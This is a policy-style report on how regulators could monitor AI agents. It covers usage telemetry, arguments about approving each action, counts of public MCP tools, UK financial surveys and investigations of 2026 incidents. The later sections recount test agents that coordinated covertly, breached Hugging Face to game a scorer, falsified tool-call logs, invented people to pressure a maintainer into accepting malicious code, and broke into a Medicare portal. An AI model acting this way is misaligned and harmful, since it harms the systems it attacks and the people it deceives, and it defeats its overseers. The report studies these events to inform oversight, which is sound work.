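OpenAI has published comparable data on Codex, its agent for coding and other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. It also reports that people were handing over larger tasks. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026.

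A model estimated those hours from the text of the requests. METR tested similar estimates in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) by comparing an AI judge with 34 estimates by its own staff. The judge was usually within a factor of two to three of the human figure, with some larger misses. With errors of that size, a task that a model puts at eight hours could take less than three hours or as much as 24 by a person's estimate. METR used a different judge, so this is only a rough guide to OpenAI's error. A constant error would affect the trend less than any single month's figure.

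A more basic problem is that the figure counts people who sent at least one such request in a month, so heavier use could raise it even if the typical request hadn't changed. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10 per cent chance of sending at least one large request, and someone who sends 30 has a 26 per cent chance. The sample was also narrow. It included 0.1 per cent of individual accounts, all from people who let OpenAI train models on their data, so the figure doesn't cover business use.

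The Codex data are more informative about how many agents one person supervises. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of business and individual users never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7 per cent never did, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once at some point. Someone running five agents can hardly read every step each one takes. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, because its staff have unlimited use and know the models well, but they think it may show where others are heading.

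Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. It therefore offers a view of Anthropic's product from outside Anthropic. Its figures for running time are hard to compare with those from other studies, even when they look similar, because almost every study measures something different.

| Study | What it timed | Median | Long end |
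|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | One turn | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak (99.9th percentile) |
| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | One run, including idle time | 1 minute | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Vaughan, GitHub Copilot | One session | 4.2 minutes | 178 minutes (90th percentile) |
| Johnston and colleagues, Codex at OpenAI | All of one person's turns in a day, added together | 2.5 hours | About 71 hours (99th percentile) |

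The last figure can exceed 24 hours because several agents run at once. Long runs may also contain little work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that only checked something every ten minutes.

Jellyfish also reports that people were active for at most 30 per cent of the time in 83 per cent of the longest turns, compared with 9 per cent of ordinary turns. The method nearly guarantees this difference. A turn ends when the person next types something, so a long turn is one in which the person hasn't typed for a long time. They may have been reading along or away from the computer.

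Comparisons over time will also get harder. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, so the company changed its sampling and added a new classifier. The changes are sensible, but a regulator following a trend across them needs figures from both methods for the same month. Otherwise a jump could reflect the new method rather than a change in use.

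### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic's one firm conclusion for governments from its February study is that they should look at whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action it takes. Anthropic argues that such approval rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The data do support the point about friction. A rule of this kind would require about 44 approvals in a Copilot session of average length, many of them for trivial steps such as opening a file. People asked to approve that many steps may well stop reading the requests. The most experienced users also choose to give fewer approvals, although they could have kept the default.

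The data show very little about safety because the study didn't measure harm. It didn't compare mistakes in sessions where people approved each action with mistakes in sessions run on full auto-approval. Experienced users' preference for auto-approval shows that it is convenient, and perhaps that it seldom went badly wrong for them, but it can't show what approving each action would have prevented.

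The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching. Someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing one, while someone on auto-approval can do so only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even as people's total attention falls. The two curves also don't show that the users who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The published list has no category for stopping a harmful action, though some of the corrections may have done that.

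It is also doubtful that the result applies to work other than programming. A programmer can test code before releasing it and can usually restore the old version. The furniture maker's bookkeeper, watching payments go out, may not notice a wrong account number until the money has left. Anthropic itself says that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take a different form, where an agent's work is harder to check.

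The recommendation is also broader than the evidence, which is a larger problem. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, but also against requiring "particular forms of involvement" in general. That would include a rule that a person must approve payments above €5,000, even though the objection that approvals cause friction barely applies to such a rule. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, approving only those would take about eight decisions per thousand calls. A coding agent might need almost no approvals, while an agent that sends refunds would need one per task, but approvals would be most useful for the refund agent. The study provides no evidence against Stein's suggestion of human authentication for large transfers.

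Such a rule could use the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A regulator could let the bookkeeper only observe while the agent sorts invoices, but require her to approve large payments.

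Anthropic has an interest in the findings because it sells agents, and a rule that made them slower to use would probably cost it money. It also chose the questions, supplied the model that classified the data and controls access to the records. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Anthropic did publish caveats that weaken its own headline figures. Claude Code also asks for approval by default. Both facts suggest good faith, but outsiders can't check the central numbers. Other researchers have collected open data, such as the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), but these come from programmers whose logs are public, and nobody can use them to recalculate Anthropic's percentages.

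Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude usage, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregate results themselves.

The same arrangement would suit a study of approvals and harm. Researchers could compare approved and auto-approved Claude Code sessions on similar tasks, counting deleted files, leaked passwords and changes that someone later had to reverse. A simple comparison would probably make auto-approval look safer than it is, because people are likely to switch it on for work they consider safe. Anthropic could avoid this by randomly assigning new users one of the two settings as the default, with full auto-approval limited to workspaces where a mistake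 can do little damage. Until someone runs such a test, a regulator can cite the February study to argue against requiring approval for every file edit, but not against requiring it for large payments.

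## What can governments learn from public sources?

Governments don't need a developer's permission to study the tools that programmers publish for agents. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, are on public websites with a description of each tool. In March 2026, Stein reported on 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, which programmers had published between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. Outsiders could repeat this count, unlike Anthropic's figures. It shows what agents are equipped to do, but gives only indirect evidence of what they do.

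### How the study counted and labelled tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, tags, description or readme file (the introductory page). GitHub supplied 16,956 of the final servers, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, supplied 2,437. Two well-known lists of servers added nothing new, which suggests that the search missed few prominent ones. About a quarter of the initial 73,338 candidates remained after Stein removed duplicates and projects without at least one star (GitHub's form of bookmark) and had Claude discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code.

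Claude then labelled each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). For the furniture maker's bookkeeping agent, a tool that opens an invoice is a perception tool and one that pays it is an action tool. Claude also judged whether each server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's API, or a general one, such as the open web.

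Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks, to find out what kind of work the tools support. Its 18,796 tasks don't fit into one request to a model, so Claude matched each tool in steps, choosing one of 12 broad areas of work, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task. The narrower choices were less reliable, so the study mostly reports results for the broad areas. O\*NET also includes workers' survey ratings of how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Each tool gets the score of its matching occupation, which is a crude measure of stakes. Medical tools, for example, match a high-stakes occupation, but they process images and don't authorise prescriptions.

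The study estimated use from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the standard sites for installing JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, had download data.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 servers or 100 tools. They chose their own labels without seeing Claude's, which is a stricter test than asking whether Claude's answer seems acceptable. The kappa column in the table shows the judges' agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

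| Label | Agreement with Claude | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad area of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Broad area of work, by tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Type of payment function | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow or general environment | 72% | 0.3 |

The 78 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Claude labelled 68 per cent of servers as information technology. Someone who gave every server that label would have agreed with Claude about two thirds of the time. The distinction between narrow and general environments is the least dependable, because the judges often disagreed with one another about it. The study's main finding depends on the distinction between perception, reasoning and action, which was the most dependable.

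### More tools that act, mostly for programmers

Action tools rose from 27 per cent of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. (The AI Security Institute's web summary of Stein's study gives a starting figure of 24 per cent.) Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of general-purpose downloads involved action tools.

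These percentages are based on server downloads rather than tool calls. The study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, though the person may have installed it just to try it. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and another installs a weather server with one perception tool, action tools make up 95 per cent of the resulting "use", even if the first person never runs the server again.

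Just 13 servers also account for 79 per cent of downloads on npm, and Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the results. Among servers from registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the action share rose even more, from 21 to 71 per cent. This supports the general trend but is not an independent check, since these servers account for 45 million of the study's 78 million downloads.

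The study probably understates the rise because, for servers created before October 2025, it used the readme file as it stood on 1 October 2025. A server that could only read data in late 2024 but gained the ability to edit it the next summer is counted as an action server from the beginning. The true share of action tools in 2024 may therefore have been below 27 per cent.

Developers are increasingly installing tools that let agents change things, and the shift is large enough that some real change seems likely. The 65 per cent figure for these action tools is a share of installations and doesn't measure how often agents take actions. The category is also very broad, covering both editing a text file and sending cryptocurrency. Most action tools match medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations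 than the overall pattern would predict.

Software and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18 per cent of tools but only 5 per cent of server downloads. The download figure probably exaggerates software's dominance, because programmers are the people who install packages from npm and PyPI. Smithery also records the use of servers that don't need to be downloaded. Stein's main text gives the IT share there as 80 per cent, but an appendix gives lower figures.

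Public inventories of finished agents avoid the problem of counting downloads. The AI Agent Index, which Stein summarises, documented 67 deployed agents and found that about three quarters specialised in software engineering or computer use. An inventory gives an agent with ten users the same weight as one with ten million, so it is a better guide to which agents are on the market than to how much people use them.

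The paper gives conflicting figures for the United States' share of downloads. The share is about half in the results section and 49.7 per cent in a comparison with other studies, but 57 per cent in the conclusion. "About half" is the better supported figure. It is based only on downloads from PyPI, whose users are mostly in Western countries, and on the network addresses of the machines that downloaded the software, so a British company that rents servers in Virginia would count as American.

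### Did payment tools grow unusually fast?

Servers with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. By then they made up about 8 per cent of all servers. The total number of public tools rose 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to about 177,000. Comparing servers with tools is rough, but it suggests that payment servers grew about as fast as everything else. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the 34-fold rise alone that developers were turning to payments in particular.

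It is also unclear how many of the 1,578 servers can move money. Stein describes them in the text as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments". The chart's classification has four levels: viewing payment information, creating a payment request, paying through a company such as Stripe, and paying directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet. A server that only displays old invoices would be at the first level. For a financial regulator, the number of servers at the fourth level matters most, because those payments may be impossible to reverse. The Stein summary notes a concentration in such cryptocurrency tools.

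### Agents that the count can't see

Companies also build tools they never publish. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to put the code on GitHub, so some of the most consequential tools are likely to be missing from public sources. The download data also leave out copies that companies store internally and ready-made connections that users add inside a chatbot such as Claude. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones businesses use routinely.

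General-purpose tools cause a different problem because they are visible but reveal little about what agents use them for. If the furniture maker's agent pays suppliers through the bank's website, the only public trace may be one more download of a browser tool, which could also be used to book a train or fill in a tax return. As agents rely more on browsers, a count of payment servers will miss a growing share of payments. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are sets of instructions for using tools on a particular task. A skill called "pay supplier invoices" would show its purpose much more clearly than a browser tool does.

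Agents may eventually make their own tools, use them once and never publish them. The study found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. It relied on labels that coding agents leave in a project's history, so some of this rise could come from better labelling. These servers were still public, but Stein says the method will stop being useful if agents build tools as they need them.

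### What has the Bank of England done with it?

The tool monitor is part of the AI Security Institute's collaboration with the Bank of England, and the study describes the payments work as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The monitor was meant as an early scan. If it showed many new tools for cryptocurrency payments, the authorities would know whom to interview and which usage data to request. Tool counts can't measure the four financial indicators described earlier, such as agents' share of all transactions, but they can help authorities decide when to start measuring them.

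*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists measures that regulators might one day take. Regulators could require registration of digital wallets that agents control, limit the number or value of payments from them, flag unusual transactions, or prepare to cut agents off in an emergency. The post describes these measures as reversible if fears about agents prove overstated. A count of public servers could not reasonably justify any of them.

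As of early December 2026, the Bank does not appear to have announced any decision based on the tool data. Its public statements on agents have been assessments and research plans. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed agentic AI in ways that would present systemic risk, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) and the Bank's reply to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

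In November the Financial Policy Committee still considered agent use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. A simulation can test whether agents would sell at the same moment, which a count of tools can't show. The tool data may have helped officials decide what to ask firms, but public sources wouldn't show this.

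### What firms report about their own agents

The Bank also ran a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

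Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of surveyed financial firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. This is compatible with the rise in payment servers because anyone can publish a cryptocurrency tool on GitHub, while the survey covered financial firms' own systems. Both sources could miss the furniture maker's agent, because it uses a browser instead of a payment server and the bank that receives its orders didn't deploy it.

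The survey percentages also give every firm equal weight. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten largest users among the respondents had 43 per cent of all reported AI systems and 62 per cent of those that firms rated as highly material. One of those ten letting agents make payments could matter more than fifty small firms doing so, but would add only one percentage point to the result. The figures are also hard to compare over time, because the mix of respondents and the questions changed between 2024 and 2026.

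Surveys elsewhere give quite different numbers. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30 per cent were using agentic AI. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 21 per cent of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. The surveys asked different kinds of organisation, and respondents may have understood "agent" differently, so the results don't show that British financial firms are far ahead of Hong Kong's in adopting agents or that they are behind other organisations in letting agents make payments.

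Surveys can also reveal unpublished limits on agents. Stein notes that *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 68 per cent of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. A public description of a tool can't show this limit, because each company sets it when setting up its agent.

### Choosing where to start

Stein compares four methods that governments could use to monitor agents. The table simplifies the ratings.

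| Method | When a new use shows up | What it covers | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Early, often before wide use | Published tools and some downloads | Hard to tell who uses a tool | Early scanning |
| Web scraping of news, job adverts and company sites | Early, once a company announces it | Named companies and their products | Announcements may lack detail | Early scanning |
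| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | Months or a year later | Chosen firms, including private uses | Slow and expensive | In-depth analysis |
| Usage data from model or agent providers | Once people start using it | Potentially very wide | Needs access, and providers may not monitor the highest-stakes uses | Scanning and in-depth analysis |

The comparison uses the example of a cryptocurrency wallet for agents, built on the services of the exchange Coinbase. A server for it appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one in April, and Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in mid-2025. Surveys had not yet recorded such wallets. In another case, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT.

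Both examples are successes chosen with hindsight. To judge how useful the signal is, a regulator would also need to know how many new tools were little used. The download figures suggest that most were, since a tenth of the servers on npm account for 93 per cent of downloads. A regulator that sees a new payment server therefore has reason to check its downloads a few months later, but little reason to summon a bank.

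A regulator that doesn't know whether agents are being used for a particular purpose should start with public tools. An energy regulator, for example, could check in an afternoon whether anyone has published tools that let agents control heating systems. The search costs little, needs nobody's cooperation and collects very little information about people. If it found nothing, such tools might still exist, because an energy company could have built them privately.

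Web scraping is a better first step for questions about particular companies. A regulator that wants to know which banks offer customers a payment agent can collect banks' product pages and job adverts, which, unlike download counts, identify the company. Companies have reasons to exaggerate in announcements, though, so the results can help a regulator list firms to question but are a poor measure of how much their agents do.

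A survey is a sensible first step when the regulator already knows which firms matter and needs information they keep private. A central bank worried about agents in payment systems can ask the operators whether any agent can release a payment without approval. There may be only a few operators, and a public search would probably miss their internal tools. Surveys are too slow for fast-moving uses. The Bank of England and the FCA published surveys in 2024 and 2026, and nearly all the tools in Stein's count appeared between the two.

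Governments should start with usage data when a decision depends on amounts, timing or sequences of actions, such as when a supervisor tracks agents' share of payments or investigates an incident. Public tools and surveys do not show these in enough detail.

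## What do logs reveal after an incident?

In the summer of 2026, investigators of three incidents had far fuller records than regulators usually get. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In another, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. In the third, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

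All of these agents were running in tests or training, without the usual safeguards of public products. Studies of customers' usage, such as Anthropic's, would have missed them. But the organisations running them had detailed logs, in many cases including the text in which the agent reasons before it acts, and had little customer privacy to protect. If a question can't be answered from such logs, an ordinary company is unlikely to be able to answer it from the logs of its bookkeeping agent.

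### How two companies found they had the same incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what AI agents did in July while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

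Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

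Hugging Face had traces of an intruder, and OpenAI had logs of agents but didn't know about their victim. A few matching identifiers were enough to connect the two investigations, without anyone needing to read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI's staff made the connection the same day they found the credentials.

Agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, so the alert was partly luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to look at the right logs.

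Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the same type of test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and preserved its storage. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time.

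OpenAI already had the records, but the information didn't reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off, so more detailed logs would not have solved this problem. The decision on 27 June not to stop the test may explain more about the incident than anything an agent wrote. A regulator investigating such a case would therefore need the company's alerts and internal decisions as well as the agents' logs.

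### What METR could and couldn't learn in six days

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including the raw reasoning, and a copy of the messages on the main board. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

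OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

The researchers' access to transcripts improved during the investigation. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. That set was useful for studying how the attackers worked, but it was a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

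The researchers then tested whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimated that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of it. A regulator could check a company's disclosure the same way, by sampling from one record and looking for matching entries in another. That check would be stronger if the two records came from different companies, whereas both records in this test came from OpenAI.

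The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, after Hugging Face published its post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents opened or copied, but not this motive. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

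Even so, the transcripts had serious gaps. They gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate when each action happened, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because system resets had erased it.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the record by making a tool call look different from what really happened. All the examples found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones. METR's running list of earlier cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, says that none of the agents in it took effective steps to erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could catch every case. The July transcripts make it harder to assume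 that this will remain true.

The message-board copy may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the record in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

There was also far too much text for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR is less confident in its findings than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. An authority that demands complete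 logs will face the same problem unless it has a reliable way to analyse them.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also did not examine the further compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI's own report covers some of these matters, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

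METR also acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism of the terms seems fair, but METR obtained much better data by going back and asking for it, so the investigation was more than a formality.

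### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a product's failure rate

AISI found its incident much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July, so up to three days had passed before the alert. AISI says that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

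AISI had records of every run, so it could search for other cases. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone relying on the edited page could have been misled, but AISI also had the agent's own records.

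Those records did not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The technical report, which Willison quotes, calls this uncertain, and AISI says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence about its aims, but investigators can't always learn what they most want to know from it.

Agents misbehaved like this in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent), but that rate can't be applied to ordinary use, such as paying an invoice for a bookkeeper, where none of the test conditions are present. AISI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. The task was a difficult hacking exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended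 limits.

The 8 per cent also depends on how many times AISI ran each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

At these rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 26 runs with unsanctioned actions, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced three or four. Misbehaviour in one run could also make it more likely in another, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

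The results show that this behaviour is possible, which is a good reason to look for it in products. But the rate in products could be far lower and still produce many incidents. If one session in a million went wrong and customers ran 100 million sessions a month, there would be 100 incidents a month. The real rate can only be measured from the logs of products running with customers' usual safeguards.

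AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly companies have searched their logs. The Medicare case shows how long a logged incident can go unnoticed.

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard about its portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, the date some reports give), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the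 review followed the Hugging Face incident.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government announced the incident on 24 September.

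OpenAI's security team therefore did not record the incident for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, and the public learned of it 14 days after that. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to check its runs soon after they finished. That is easier to recommend in hindsight, since the bad run was one among billions, but an automated search for agents entering outside systems would have been a reasonable precaution.

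According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even a short, incomplete warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the weakness and save its own server logs while OpenAI continued to investigate.

Those server logs matter because the Australian systems had not detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Until the agency did its own analysis, nearly everything it knew came from OpenAI, whose agent had broken in. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and that its review had found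 no evidence of access to patient-level records.

"No evidence" of access could mean that complete records show none, or that the records are incomplete and may have missed it. The best check would be to compare the agent's transcript with the portal's logs from 19 June. If an agency in this position kept such logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted them before OpenAI documented the incident.

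### Is a 70-day delay normal?

Manifold Security, which sells products for detecting and responding to threats from AI agents, has compiled a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures included the exact model and version for only 12 per cent of the incidents, or about seven, and the full root cause for 24 per cent.

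Manifold has a commercial interest in these findings, since slow and vague disclosure gives companies a reason to buy their own monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes one such product, which maps how an agent's components interact with outside systems. The ledger's method therefore matters, but IT Brew's article does not explain how Manifold searched for incidents, who classified them or what counted as "full" disclosure. The article also says that 92 per cent of "core details" about the agents' setup were not entirely revealed, which could mean that 92 per cent of incidents lacked some detail or that 92 per cent of all details were incomplete.

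The median depends heavily on which action counts as the first. For the Hugging Face incident, the delay is 10 days if counted from the first break-in on 11 July to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It is 56 days if counted from around 26 May, when OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission. The endpoint also matters. For Medicare, the delay is 83 days to the email or 97 days to the public announcement.

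The ledger probably understates the typical delay for another reason. It runs to 30 October 2026, so it could include an incident from September only if someone disclosed it within about two months. Recent incidents that took longer to disclose are missing, as are any that companies never disclosed. The 70 days is best read as a rough figure for incidents that became public fairly quickly. It can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because the ledger has no denominator.

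Other lists use different rules. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive people. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates cases in which someone suffered real consequences from demonstrations by researchers. The AISI incident fits neither category well, since the agents approached real people during a test but AISI found no resulting harm. A regulator should not add the totals of these lists together or treat a difference between them as a trend.

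The low figure for exact models is more useful than the median, even if Manifold's coding was imperfect. If a bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice, other customers need to know whether they are running the same version. The exact version matters less when nobody outside the developer can use the model. OpenAI's long report describes the main model in the July attack only as an "internal-only research model". That may be precise enough for Hugging Face's customers, but not for an investigator who wants to know whether related models have the same fault.

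### Which records to secure first

After an incident, the organisation that ran the agent has to stop it and repair the damage, but this can destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI removed accounts that the agents had created and disabled the repositories they had used to communicate. It also restricted access to the main model, so METR could not run experiments on it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind. These steps were sensible, but an investigator would first want copies of the evidence, including the accounts and files due for removal.

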